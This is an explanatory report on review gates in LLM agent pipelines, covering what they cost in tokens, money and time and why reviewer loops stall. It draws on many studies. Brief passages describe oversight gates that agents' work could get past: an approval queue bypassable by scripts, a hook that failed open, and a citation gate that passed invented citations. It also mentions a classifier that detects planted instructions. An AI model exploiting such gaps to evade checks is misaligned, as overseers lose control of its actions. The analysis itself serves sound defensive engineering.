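# Review and verification gates in LLM agent pipelines: what they cost and why reviewer loops stall

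## What is a review gate, and how does work pass through one?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and providers bill by the token. An agent is a model running in a loop, with instructions and often with tools, to carry out part of a task. Wes Steyn, a Microsoft engineer quoted by InfoQ (2026), points out that a model alone can only generate text, and that it needs a surrounding runtime, which engineers call a harness, to call tools and keep going until a job is finished.

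Many systems divide a task among several agents and give each a role, a set of instructions that defines the agent's responsibilities. For example, one agent plans, another writes code, and a third reviews. All may run on the same model. A pipeline arranges the roles in stages, and the task passes from one stage to the next. Some stages may be ordinary programs with no model.

A review gate is a stage that inspects work and decides whether it can move on. Designers add gates to catch mistakes before later stages build on them. Each gate adds model calls and waiting time, and a gate that sends work back can start a cycle of rejection and revision with no natural end.

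### A small task, stage by stage

Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues (2026) print the record of one run of their coding pipeline in *ExecuGraph*. The task is to order courses so that each comes after its prerequisites, which programmers call topological sorting, or to return an empty list if the prerequisites form a circle. The agents ran on a code model small enough to fit on a laptop, so the record is useful for seeing how the pipeline works but gives little evidence of what stronger models can do.

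The planner received the problem statement and returned a classification (a graph problem), a method (Kahn's algorithm), an outline of the steps and an estimate of the running time. Kahn's algorithm counts each course's outstanding prerequisites, takes any course that has none, lowers the counts of the courses that depend on it, and repeats. If some counts never reach zero, the prerequisites contain a cycle.

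The coder received the problem and the plan, and returned one Python function. The reviewer received only the code and returned a short structured note. The note contained two properties that should hold (the output contains every course if there is no circle and is empty if there is one), an empty list of potential failures, and a severity of "low".

The function then went to a stage that Deekshith and colleagues call the evaluator, which ran it on five test cases in an isolated process with a five-second limit. The cases included two courses that each required the other and a set of branching dependencies. The function passed all five. Two more agents then looked for optimisations, which led to no functional change, and wrote an explanation of the code. If a test had failed, the coder would have received the error output and written a new version. The standard configuration allows two such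 retries.

Each agent works only from what the pipeline gives it. *Adversarial Review* (2026), a procedure for reviewing code with agents, requires every call to include the current version of the work, the project documents and any earlier reviews in the same loop, because reviewers have no memory. A reviewer checking the same code a second time therefore has to read most of the material again.

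### What makes a stage a gate

The topological-sort run had two checks, only one of which was a gate. The pipeline recorded the reviewer's note but sent the code to the tests regardless of the note's contents. Deekshith and colleagues designed it this way partly because a confidently wrong reviewer had blocked correct code during early development. The evaluator's check was the gate, because its result determined whether the coder ran again.

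*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes the same distinction between advisory reviews and effective gates. An advisory review can record a rejection without preventing the rejected action. An effective gate connects the verdict to an enforcement point, so a rejection changes what can run next. A practical way to test a gate is to make it reject something and see whether anything different happens.

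Jarmak's own systems did not always pass this test. In two of them, a diagram would have shown a gate that work could in fact get past. One had an approval queue meant to hold certain actions for a person, but scripts could bypass it because components were missing. The other had a hook meant to block code changes until there was a reproducible failure. The hook failed open, meaning it stopped enforcing anything, when a program it depended on was missing from the machine.

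### Who judges

A deterministic gate is ordinary code, such as a test suite, a type checker or a format check. It usually takes few resources to run, and argument can't change its result. But it can check only what someone has written as a rule, so code can pass every test and still have faults the tests don't cover. Jarmak warns that the rule may not fully capture the property the gate is credited with checking.

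A model reviewer is a gate whose verdict comes from a language model. In a simple version used by Tanveer (2026) in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, the reviewer reads a mathematics problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and returns "accept" or "reject" with a written critique. A model can also assess qualities that have no test, and the criteria for the reviewer in *Adversarial Review* include clarity, feasibility and architecture. However, a model's verdict can change with the wording of the prompt. Deekshith and colleagues cite a benchmark, JudgeSense, in which thirteen models judged the coherence of texts. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning flipped between 8.5% and 61.3% of their decisions, depending on the model.

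The judge can also be a person. Jarmak calls such gates attentional because they work only if the person is attentive, and a tired reviewer with a long queue may click through without examining the work. Some designs combine judges. In *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a screening component either passes a piece of work or escalates it to a language-model reviewer, which decides whether it passes and writes feedback for the revision.

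Any gate will sometimes fail to return a verdict, because the checking program crashes or the model returns an empty reply. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict for this, "incapacity", alongside "pass" and "reject". It applies only to malformed calls and to missing or unreadable files that belong to the gate itself. An empty or garbled submission counts as a rejection, since the worker was responsible for producing a proper one. Tanveer instead counted unreadable reviews as acceptances. For one reviewer, 16 reviews in 100 were unreadable, so a fair number of its acceptances were not judgements.

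### What a rejection does

The familiar kind of gate, the returning gate, sends work back to an earlier stage for revision. In Tanveer's experiment, the worker then receives its own solution and the critique. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) give a larger example in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, which turns seven historical systems of government into agent pipelines. In their version of Tang-dynasty China, a planner, the Zhongshu, sends proposals to a gate, the Menxia. The gate either rejects a proposal and returns it to the planner or approves it and passes it to six ministries, which carry it out in parallel.

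A terminating gate ends the task when it rejects the work. Fei and colleagues' United States federal pipeline has five such gates in sequence, and any of them can permanently reject a proposal. Because rejected work is never revised, the pipeline cannot get stuck in a cycle of revisions, but a single mistaken rejection loses the task.

In a looser arrangement, the reviewer rewrites the work. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (Zettl and Gosmar, 2026) measures a planner-coder-reviewer pipeline in which the reviewer's output is the finished code. The reviewer can fix the coder's mistakes or introduce new ones, and nothing checks its output afterwards. Strictly speaking, this stage isn't a gate, because it always passes something on. This section includes it because people use the same name for it, and because its costs and errors differ from those of a reviewer that can only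 approve or reject.

### What limits the cycle

With a returning gate, the reviewer sends rejected work back to the worker, who revises and resubmits it. This cycle is a reviewer loop, and one revision followed by one review is a round. Pipelines usually cap the number of rounds, as the topological-sort pipeline does with its two retries. In Tanveer's design, the worker revises only once and nobody reviews the result, so the revised answer goes forward even if it is worse than the original.

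A step budget limits the total number of stage executions in a run, and Fei and colleagues set theirs at 32. In their Tang pipeline, each rejection uses at least two more steps, one for the planner and one for the gate. If repeated rejections use up the budget before the task is finished, they call the result a gate-loop failure. More generally, a loop has stalled when it keeps running without getting closer to acceptable work.

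Some loops have neither limit. An instruction to revise until the reviewer approves is easy to write and contains no number.

A pipeline with a limit also needs a rule for what happens when the loop reaches it. The topological-sort pipeline stops writing new versions, keeps the failed result on record, and goes on to its explanation stage. Fei and colleagues offer an optional component, LoopGuard, that forces an approval after a set number of consecutive rejections. This ends the loop but lets through work that the gate has never accepted.

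### How a gate can be wrong

A false acceptance occurs when a gate passes defective work. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a clear example in their own gate, which was meant to catch invented legal citations. The gate built its search pattern from the same list of references it used to check the citations. An invented citation to a law report missing from that list did not match the pattern, so the gate passed it without checking it.

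A false rejection occurs when a reviewer rejects sound work. In Tanveer's experiment, a model answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. When the model reviewed its own answers, it rejected 18 of the 52 correct ones. A reviewer from a different model family rejected 1 of the 52.

A regression is a revision that breaks something that worked before. After those 18 mistaken rejections, the worker kept its answer 15 times and changed a correct answer to a wrong one three times. The worker introduced those three errors when it revised its answers, but the mistaken rejections prompted it to revise.

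These errors come as rates. The false-acceptance rate, e, is the share of defective submissions that pass, and the false-rejection rate, β, is the share of sound submissions that fail. If a fraction s of all submissions is sound, the chance p that a submission passes is

p = s(1 − β) + (1 − s)e.

Tanveer's reviewer from the other model family accepted 51 of the 52 correct answers and 21 of the 48 wrong ones, so β is 0.02, e is 0.44 and p is 0.72. When the model reviewed its own work, p was only 0.41 on the same answers. A low approval chance can therefore result from poor work or a harsh reviewer, and we can't tell which from p alone.

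### Gate density

Fei and colleagues also proposed a measure of how much of a pipeline consists of checking, which they went on to examine as a predictor of overhead. Gate density, ρ, is the number of gate stages g divided by the number of all stages |S|:

ρ = g / |S|.

The stage count includes the final stage, which in their software only marks the task as done. The Tang pipeline has six stages and one gate, so its gate density is ρ = 1/6 ≈ 0.17. The United States federal pipeline has nine stages and five gates, so its density is 5/9 ≈ 0.56. A single agent working without review has two stages, the agent and the end marker, and no gates, so its density is zero.

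By the same method, the topological-sort pipeline has seven stages (six agents and the end) and one gate, so its density is about 0.14. Counting the advisory reviewer as a gate would double that to 0.29, so the density depends on the earlier distinction between a gate and a comment.

The measure, ρ, is based on a pipeline's plan, so a gate counts once whether it runs once or fifteen times. ρ also does not depend on who judges the work or what happens after a rejection. For example, the federal pipeline's five terminating gates would give the same value of 0.56 if they each returned work for revision instead.

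### Where the pattern came from

The reviewer loop has two recent precursors, both from 2023. In Madaan and colleagues' Self-Refine, a model criticised its own output and then improved it, over several passes. Qian and colleagues' ChatDev and Hong and colleagues' MetaGPT divided the work and its review among separate agents, organised like the staff of a software company, each with a role in a fixed sequence. Zettl and Gosmar credit MetaGPT and AutoGen, a framework for conversations among agents, with popularising the planner, implementer and reviewer arrangement.

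Current frameworks include ready-made parts for building gates. According to CrewAI's documentation, developers can give a task "guardrails", functions that validate its output before the next task begins. A failed validation triggers up to three retries by default. Microsoft describes workflows in its Agent Framework as executors, which may be agents or custom code, connected by edges. A gate in this framework amounts to a conditional edge. In an example from Microsoft (2025), a function uses the reviewer's result to determine the next step, which is either handling the review or saving the draft.

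A loop can also limit the number of rounds without having a review gate. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe an agent harness, released by DeepSeek in August 2026, that gives the same objective to one fresh worker after another, up to a maximum number of rounds. The harness's documentation states that completion rests on "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

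## What does adding a review stage cost in tokens, money and time?

A review stage adds at least one model call. Providers bill for input and output tokens, and output usually costs several times more per token. In October 2026, Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. Output also takes most of the time, because a model generates tokens one at a time but processes the prompt much faster.

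### Where the extra tokens come from

Reviewers have no memory, so the prompt for a review has to repeat the task and add the draft and the reviewer's instructions. The reviewer then writes a verdict and usually a critique. Many models also reason before they answer. Providers bill this reasoning as output even though it never appears in the reply, so a one-word verdict can cost far more than one word of output. If the reviewer rejects the draft, the worker's next prompt has to include the task, the old draft and the critique.

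In an experiment by Zettl and Gosmar, the prompt averaged 893 tokens when one model wrote a Python class in a single call. When a planner, a coder and a reviewer shared the same task, their prompts totaled 4,257 tokens. Three copies of the task would account for about 2,700 of these, and the plan, the draft code and the role instructions would make up the rest.

Agents that use tools add a further cost, because an agent makes many calls and each call carries the conversation so far. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, recorded eight models fixing real software issues, and in their setup the full history of prompts and replies went unchanged into every later round. Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of b tokens and each call adds c tokens to the conversation. Over n calls it reads

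nb + cn(n − 1)/2

input tokens. With b = 2,000 and c = 1,000, ten calls read 65,000 tokens and twenty calls read 230,000. A long critique early in a conversation is therefore more expensive than the same critique at the end, since the agent pays to read it again on every call in between.

Costs also vary a lot between runs. Bai and colleagues ran each problem four times with each model, and on average the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Comparing a single run with a reviewer to a single run without one therefore can't show how much the reviewer cost.

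### What caching changes

With prompt caching, providers can store the processed form of a prompt's opening text and charge less when a later call begins with the same text. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that caching can lower the price of repeated text but does not reduce the number of tokens processed.

In their baseline runs, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used an average of 3.7 million tokens per issue with the small Claude Haiku 4.5 model. About 98% of these were cache reads, meaning repeated text that the provider had already stored. The agent's own output was roughly 17,000 tokens. Bai and colleagues found that input tokens drove the overall cost of their coding agents even with caching.

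A separate reviewer benefits less from prompt caching than an agent continuing its own conversation. The provider can reuse a stored prompt only where the new one matches it from the beginning, so a reviewer whose prompt opens with different instructions can't reuse what was stored for the coder. In a second round, the reviewer can reuse its own earlier prompt, but only up to the first changed line. Putting the stable material (instructions, then the task) before the draft should keep more of the prompt reusable.

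### A pipeline against a single call

Zettl and Gosmar tested 135 Python tasks from two public benchmarks. The 50 tasks from HumanEval required one function each, and the 85 from ClassEval required a class with several methods. They ran each task three times under each of six conditions, for a total of 2,430 runs. A run counted as solved only if the code passed every test.

The strong model was Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper one was Claude Haiku 5.5, which cost one fortieth as much for both input and output. Two conditions were single calls, one to each model. In a third, Haiku read the task and routed it to one of the two models. The other three conditions were planner-coder-reviewer pipelines. The first passed text directly between Opus calls. The second ran the same roles as separate programs that exchanged messages through the Open Floor Protocol, a standard for communication between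 agents. The third also used the protocol but gave the planner and reviewer roles to Haiku. Zettl and Gosmar fixed the reasoning effort for every call and used no prompt caching.

On the single functions, every condition solved at least 98.7% of runs, so review had almost nothing to fix. The classes were harder:

| Condition (85 class tasks) | Runs solved | Cost per solved task | Median time | Mean tokens in / out |
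|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, Opus | 90.2% | $0.0287 | 8.4 s | 893 / 1,114 |
| Single call, Haiku | 52.5% | $0.0020 | 6.4 s | 893 / 1,942 |
| Router | 55.3% | $0.0090 | 7.7 s | 1,847 / 1,860 |
| Pipeline, direct calls, all Opus | 89.4% | $0.0875 | 26.2 s | 4,257 / 3,060 |
| Pipeline, protocol, all Opus | 87.8% | $0.0898 | 26.6 s | 4,263 / 3,092 |
| Pipeline, protocol, Haiku plans and reviews | 77.3% | $0.0429 | 20.8 s | 4,633 / 4,381 |

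Over all 135 tasks, the all-Opus pipeline on the protocol cost 3.22 times as much as a single Opus call and took 3.24 times as long. Its solve rate was 1.5 percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be chance (the 95% interval runs from 4.0 points lower to 1.0 higher). Zettl and Gosmar predicted before the experiment that this pipeline would solve more of the class tasks than a single call, but the results did not support this prediction.

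The pipeline produced 2.95 times as many output tokens as a single call on the same task, a ratio called token inflation, or α. Input tokens grew more, by a factor of 4.89, because later stages had to receive context that the single call already had. Output inflation was higher on the shorter tasks, at 4.18 for functions and 2.78 for classes, apparently because a plan and a review have a minimum length however small the program is.

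Caching would not have made this pipeline much cheaper relative to a single call. Most of the money went on output, so even if input had been free for both, the pipeline would have cost 2.95 times as much as the single call, down from 3.22.

The protocol for passing messages between agents took a median of 7.2 milliseconds per handoff, or 0.11% of the pipeline's running time. All the agents were on one machine, which is the best case, but Zettl and Gosmar calculate that even a hundredfold increase in handoff time would add only about two seconds to a pipeline that takes about twenty. The time went into generating text, which Opus did at about 115 output tokens per second, and each stage in a sequence must wait for the previous one to finish.

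### When does a cheaper model pay for the extra stages?

A pipeline can give its easier roles to a cheaper model, which a single call can't do. Zettl and Gosmar worked out when this saving outweighs the extra tokens. Suppose a single call to the strong model writes O tokens at a price of 1 each, so that it costs O. The pipeline writes αO tokens. The cheap model writes a fraction f of them at price r, and the strong model writes the rest at full price. Counting only output, the pipeline's cost divided by the single call's is

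α[(1 − f) + fr].

The pipeline is cheaper if this is below 1. Solving for f gives the break-even condition:

f > (α − 1) / [α(1 − r)].

Since f can't be more than 1, there is also a limit on α. If the cheap model writes everything, the cost ratio becomes αr, which is below 1 only when

α < 1/r.

Above that limit, no division of roles makes the pipeline cheaper than the strong single call.

A pipeline with α = 3 can save money if the cheap model is one fifth of the strong model's price, because the limit is then 5. To break even, the cheap model must handle a fraction f of the tokens equal to 2/(3 × 0.8), or about 83%. If the three roles write equal amounts and the cheap model does the planning and reviewing, f is only 67%. The cost ratio is then 3 × (0.333 + 0.667 × 0.2) = 1.4, so the pipeline costs 40% more than the single call. Moving the coder to the cheap model as well would lower the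 ratio to 0.6, but the obvious alternative would then be one call to the cheap model, at 0.2. If the cheap model is half the strong model's price, the limit is 2, and a pipeline with α = 3 can't break even.

In the experiment, r was 0.025, so the limit was 40 and hardly mattered. With α at 2.95, the cheap model had to write at least 68% of the output to break even. It wrote 74%. The formula therefore predicted a cost of 0.81 times that of the single call, but the actual cost was 1.27 times.

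Part of the prediction error comes from leaving out input tokens. A fuller formula that includes them predicted 1.02. The rest comes from assuming that Haiku would write as much as Opus had in the same roles. Haiku reasoned at greater length, and α rose from 2.95 to 4.10. Zettl and Gosmar conclude that anyone using the formula has to measure α with the models they intend to use.

Haiku's extra reasoning raised the token count more than the cost, though, because each Haiku token cost a fortieth as much as an Opus token. The coder, the only role still on Opus, accounted for 92.9% of the mixed pipeline's cost, or about 1.18 times the cost of a single Opus call doing the whole task. The forecast of 1.02 implies that the coder would cost only about 0.96. (If the coder's cost is x, the other two roles cost 3.22 − x at Opus prices, and x + (3.22 − x)/40 = 1.02.) Most of the overrun therefore came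 from the coder, which used more tokens when it worked from Haiku's plan. On these figures, the pipeline would have cost more than the single Opus call even if planning and reviewing had been free.

Time is harder to recover than money because Haiku was forty times cheaper than Opus but only about twice as fast, at 244 tokens per second. Replacing r with the ratio of the speeds, 0.47, gives a limit on α of about 2.1, which the pipeline already exceeded. The mixed pipeline took 2.6 times as long as the single call.

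Using a cheaper model for some roles also lowered accuracy. The mixed pipeline's solve rate was 8.1 percentage points lower than the single Opus call's. Haiku, as the reviewer, produced the final code. The experiment can't separate the effect of a weak plan from that of a weak review.

A cheap model can save money without any pipeline if a router can predict which tasks it will solve. Zettl and Gosmar calculated that always choosing the better single call for each task would have solved 94.3% of runs at half of Opus's cost per solved task. Their actual router sent 86.7% of the class runs to Haiku and solved only 71.4% of all runs.

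### How much of the cost belongs to the reviewer?

The threefold cost comes from adding both a planner and a reviewer. By the calculation above, the two roles together cost roughly 2.3 times as much as a single call. The reviewer's share of that is unknown because no condition had a coder and a reviewer without a planner.

This reviewer returned the finished code, so it wrote more output than a reviewer that accepts or rejects with a short critique. However, the pipeline ran straight through once, whereas a gate that sends work back adds another revision and another review each time it rejects.

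Barrak (2025) found a similar cost in an older experiment, reported in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. Planner-executor-critic pipelines, tested on 673 multiple-choice questions with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, cost about two to three times as much as single models. Barrak also describes them as roughly eight to ten times slower, with median times rising from about 2 seconds in the lightest setups to 20 to 25 seconds in the heaviest. But that comparison mixes models of very different speeds. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 11 to 15 seconds to answer on its own, so the extra stages probably explain only part of the delay.

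Counting tokens by stage comes closer to isolating review. *Tokenomics* (Salim, Khatoonabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatDev, the simulated software company, on 30 programming tasks ranging from Fibonacci numbers to a chess game. Every agent used the August 2025 version of GPT-5. On average, code review used 59.4% of the tokens, and writing the initial code used 8.6%. Testing used 10.3% in the 12 tasks where it ran.

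Input made up only 6.9% of the tokens used in initial coding, where a short specification led to a lot of code, but 51.4% of those used in review, where the agents passed the code back and forth. Input tokens cost less than output tokens, so review's share of the bill was probably somewhat lower than its share of the tokens.

The 59.4% covers the whole review loop, including the tokens a programmer agent uses to revise the code in dialogue with the reviewer. The figure comes from one framework running one model, which newer models have since overtaken, and the study didn't test a version without review for comparison. Even so, the loop uses about seven times as many tokens as the first draft, so anyone trying to cut ChatDev's costs would start there.

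### Gates that make no model call

Some checks don't need a language model. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) puts a small classifier gate and a model reviewer in the same pipeline, which makes their costs easy to compare. The classifier looks for planted instructions by measuring how similar each sentence is to a list of known attack phrases. It runs on an ordinary processor and takes about 5 milliseconds.

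The model reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds per call, several hundred times as long as the classifier, which used no tokens. The pipeline called the reviewer five times for each piece of work. These calls used 31% of all tokens when the agents ran on GPT-5 and about 61% when they ran on small open models.

A lightweight gate can save time by ending a task early, because the later calls never happen. When the attack was in the user's own request, runs with gates finished three to four times faster than those without. Averaged over all the attacks, the gain was only 12–19%. However, the classifier has a much narrower task than the reviewer, and a list of attack phrases doesn't help decide whether a program is correct.

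A deterministic gate such as a test suite takes processor time, sometimes minutes, but uses no tokens until its output goes to a model. Processing that output can take many tokens. Sepidband and colleagues tried barring a coding agent from running any code while it worked on a repair. Token use fell to between 56% and 81% of the baseline, depending on the model and benchmark, with no statistically significant change in the share of issues solved. An agent that runs tests itself makes extra calls and adds the results to a conversation that it then rereads. A pipeline that runs the tests after the agent has finished, and returns only the failures, avoids much of this extra token use.

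Their own system, FlowPlan, replaces some of the agent's open-ended checking with a program. Before editing, the agent states how the structure of a function should change, for example by adding a branch. After the edit, the program works out the new structure and reports whether it matches the plan. With Haiku 4.5 on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, token use fell to less than half of the baseline, again without a significant change in the share of issues solved. FlowPlan also helps the agent find the fault, so the savings can't all be credited to the check. But the baseline agent used about two thirds of its tokens after its first substantial edit, while it reread files, inspected its changes and ran tests.

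Even a check that runs as ordinary code uses some tokens if the agent has to call it, because the prompt for every model call includes each tool's description, whether or not the agent uses that tool.

### When gated agents use fewer tokens

A recent experiment in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that gates add cost. It gave an agent a procurement plan and led it through 44 turns of conversation. A simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps again to test whether the agent would repeat them. In the ungated version, the agent had only the plan and the conversation. In the gated version, a separate module tracked which steps were done, gave the agent instructions for handling each request, and blocked any action that broke the rules.

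With the open model Qwen3-235B, the gated agent used 8% fewer tokens than the ungated one on ten-step plans and 21% fewer on fifteen-step plans. The difference comes from shorter replies, which the agent rereads on every later turn. An agent that has just read "already done, do not redo it" has little to work out, and its replies on the ten-step plans averaged 49 tokens instead of 69. Over 44 turns, the shorter replies would remove about 19,000 tokens of input. The measured reduction in input was 7,700, probably because the module's instructions stay in the conversation too.

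A version that gave the same instructions but never blocked actions used almost exactly the same number of tokens as the version that blocked them, so blocking did not produce the saving. Another version, with no gate, attached an up-to-date checklist to every message. It used 34% more tokens than the ungated agent on the short plans and 58% more on the long ones, because the old checklists accumulated in the conversation.

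The module calls a language model to work out which step a message refers to, but the prompt contains only the list of steps and the latest message. It stays short however long the conversation gets, whereas a model reviewer that reads the whole draft uses tokens on all of it each time.

Zhang and colleagues did not log the tokens used by these helper calls, so the measured savings are somewhat overstated. When they added an upper bound for those tokens, the gated agent used at most 88% of the ungated agent's tokens on the fifteen-step plans, which is still a clear saving. On the ten-step plans the figure is at most 100%, so the gate may have saved no tokens.

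## How does the cost grow as gates and rejections multiply?

The pipelines that Zettl and Gosmar measured ran each step once, with no work sent back, and cost about three times as much as a single call. If a gate can send work back, the cost also depends on how often it rejects work and how far back the work goes. A simple probability model provides a baseline by assuming that every submission to a gate has the same chance p of approval, whatever happened to earlier submissions. Its results are calculations rather than measurements, and real tasks often break the assumption.

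### One gate

A task reaches its kth submission only if the gate rejected the first k − 1, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(k − 1). Adding these probabilities for every k gives the expected number of submissions:

1/p.

An output needs an average of 1.25 submissions to pass review when the probability of acceptance, p, is 0.8, 2 when p = 0.5 and 5 when p = 0.2. Each submission requires the worker to produce a version and the reviewer to check it, so a stricter reviewer increases the cost of both stages.

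If the pipeline allows at most m submissions, the sum stops early and the expected number is

(1 − (1 − p)^m)/p.

In Tanveer's experiment, the approval rate p was 0.72 when a different model family reviewed the answers and 0.41 when the model reviewed its own. If those rates held for every submission, a loop with no cap would need an average of 1.4 submissions per task with the different-family reviewer and 2.4 with self-review. A cap of three submissions would save money by lowering these averages to 1.36 and 1.94, but only because the loop would give up on the 2% and 21% of tasks still unapproved at that point.

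### Several gates in a row

Suppose a pipeline has g gates, each following its own working stage. If a rejection returns work only to the stage just before the gate, each gate forms a separate loop, and the expected number of checks is

g/p.

When the gates have different approval chances, the average number of checks is the sum of 1/p over the gates, where p is each gate's approval chance, and the strictest gate can account for most of the total. Four gates at 0.9 and one at 0.2 need 9.4 checks on average, 5 of them at the 0.2 gate.

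*The 4/δ Bound* (2025) derives this result for a pipeline that writes code and proves it correct. Its four stages generate the code, compile it, find the logical conditions needed to prove its loops correct, and run an automatic solver. If each stage succeeds with probability δ, the pipeline takes 4/δ steps on average, or 8 when δ is 0.5. The paper tests the formula with 90,000 simulated runs, but the simulation uses the same constant probabilities that the formula assumes, so it can confirm the algebra but not whether a real model behaves this way.

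The cost is much higher if every rejection returns the work to the start of the pipeline. Let E(g) be the expected number of checks needed to clear g gates. The work first has to clear g − 1 gates, and then it faces one more check. That check succeeds with probability p, and otherwise everything begins again, so

E(g) = [E(g − 1) + 1]/p.

Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives

E(g) = (1 − p^g)/((1 − p)p^g).

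| Gates | p = 0.8, back one stage | p = 0.8, back to start | p = 0.5, back one stage | p = 0.5, back to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 4.8 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 10.3 | 10 | 62 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 41.6 | 20 | 2,046 |

At p = 0.5, a run passes all five gates only one time in 32, so the pipeline starts 32 times on average. The first gate does 32 of the 62 checks and the last does two. Each check also needs a run of the working stage before it, for a total of about 124 stage executions, nearly four times the budget of 32 that Fei and colleagues allowed.

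The difference between the two designs is small when approval is likely but grows very large as approval becomes less likely. *The 4/δ Bound* collects published single-attempt success rates for tasks of this kind, from 0.36 for an old code model to 0.88 for a system that writes formal assertions. With five gates and a return to the start after each rejection, a pipeline would need about 257 checks at the lower rate and 7.5 at the higher. Returning to the start can still be the right choice when a late rejection reveals a fault in the plan, because repairing only the last stage would leave the fault in place.

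### When a rejection ends the task

If each terminating gate wrongly rejects a sound submission with probability β, the chance that sound work survives g gates is

(1 − β)^g.

With five independent gates, the number in Fei and colleagues' federal pipeline, and a false-rejection rate β of 0.1, 59% of sound work would pass every gate. Tanveer's two reviewers had false-rejection rates of about 2% and 35%. Five such gates would pass 91% of sound work at the lower rate and 12% at the higher rate.

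Gates that run on the same model probably aren't independent, because they tend to object to the same things. If all five rejected the same submissions, the survival rate would be that of a single gate, which is 65% for the harsher reviewer. The actual rate for similar gates is probably between 12% and 65%.

At β = 0.1, a sound task goes through 4.1 checks on average, fewer than the number of gates, because some tasks end early. If someone resubmits each lost task from the beginning, the average rises to 6.9 checks. A pipeline that returns work to the start would need the same number at p = 0.9, because resubmitting a task repeats the same checks.

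### Prompts that grow with every rejection

Counting checks understates the cost if the worker's prompt carries every earlier draft and critique. The worker's total input is then nb + cn(n − 1)/2 tokens, where n is the number of submissions, b is the number of tokens in the first prompt and c is the number of tokens each rejection adds. The second term grows with the square of n. If b and c are both 2,000, two submissions take 6,000 input tokens, five take 30,000 and ten take 110,000.

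The number of submissions depends on the approval chance. Averaging over all the possible lengths of the loop gives an expected input of

b/p + c(1 − p)/p².

Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the expected number of submissions but, in this example, quadruples the expected input from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, apply the same reasoning to agents that call tools. They estimate that a task with seven tool calls sends about 63,000 tokens to the model and one with eighteen sends about 250,000. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern in measurements of a coding agent. Across 35 releases, failed tasks took 1.8 times as many tool calls as solved ones, but 2.7 times as many tokens. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes cached repeats as the main cause of token growth in iterative agents.

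This growth comes from a design choice, which is to resend everything with each prompt. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) points out that if each prompt stays within a fixed budget, the total grows only in proportion to the number of turns. If a reviewer loop sent just the task, the latest draft and the latest critique, ten submissions in the example above would take 38,000 input tokens instead of 110,000, but the worker would lose the record of what it had already tried. *Green SARC* (2026) calculates that limiting what each step passes on makes a 40-step loop 4.7 times cheaper. It did not find the quadratic pattern in 8,902 real chat conversations, and it attributes that pattern to agent systems that resend everything.

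### Gates in series and in parallel

Gates that run in series take the sum of their times, while gates that run in parallel on the same draft take as long as the slowest one. Five reviewers that each take ten seconds need 50 seconds in series and 10 in parallel. Real review times vary, so the saving is usually smaller. If the times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten seconds, the slowest of five takes about 23 seconds on average.

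Running gates in parallel doesn't save tokens, and it uses more when reviewers reject drafts. If five reviewers must all approve a draft, and any rejection leads to a revision that all five must approve again, both serial and parallel review take about three rounds on average at p = 0.8. In series, the first rejection ends the round and later reviewers don't run, so the average total is 10.3 checks. In parallel, all five run every round, for an average of 15.3. Parallel review therefore uses about 50% more checks, but the wait is about three review times instead of ten. It may do better in practice because the worker receives all the objections at once and can address them in one revision.

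A pipeline could also let each approval stand and send the revision only to the reviewers that objected. At p = 0.5, this would reduce the average from 160 parallel checks to 10, over about four rounds. However, a change made for one reviewer could break something another has already approved.

Gates can run in parallel only if none of them needs another's result, and this saves little time if another step takes most of it. In *Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (2026), several specialist models review an agent's situation during a consultation. The slowest specialist took a median of 13.1 seconds, but writing a memo took about four fifths of the consultation, so faster specialists would have made little difference.

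In Guerin and Guerin's test of parallel scheduling for tool calls, the fastest parallel mode averaged 9.5 seconds on ten complex queries, compared with 28.9 seconds for an agent that decided its next step after each batch of results. On simple queries, the parallel mode was slightly slower, at 3.9 seconds against 3.6, because it had to plan first. The parallel mode also used a smaller model for some calls, so the whole gain can't be attributed to parallel scheduling alone.

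*More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) recommends independent parallel reviews for a different reason. In its experiments, a second round of review gave worse results than stopping after one.

### Real rejections cluster on hard tasks

All of these formulas use the same p for every task. In practice, some tasks are easy for a given agent and some are nearly impossible, and this difference matters most when a pipeline retries.

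Suppose half of all tasks have a 90% chance of approval on each submission and the other half have a 10% chance. The easy tasks need 1.1 submissions on average and the hard ones need 10, so the overall average is 5.6. The simple model predicts only two, because it uses the average approval chance of 50%. After one round of rejections, 90% of the remaining tasks are hard, and the chance that the next submission passes falls from 50% to 18%. If even a few tasks can never pass, the average number of submissions is infinite unless the loop has a cap.

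*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) tested this with records of a coding agent, OpenHands, that had attempted each of 500 software issues four times using the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Huang calculated what would have happened if a service had retried each issue until it passed the benchmark's tests or reached a cap. Every attempt started afresh, with no feedback from the last one.

| Maximum attempts | Issues solved | Predicted with equal chances | Success rate of the last attempt | Cost per additional issue solved |
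|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | 59.7% | 60% | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | 84% | 16% | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | 93% | 7% | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | 97% | 5% | $10.14 |

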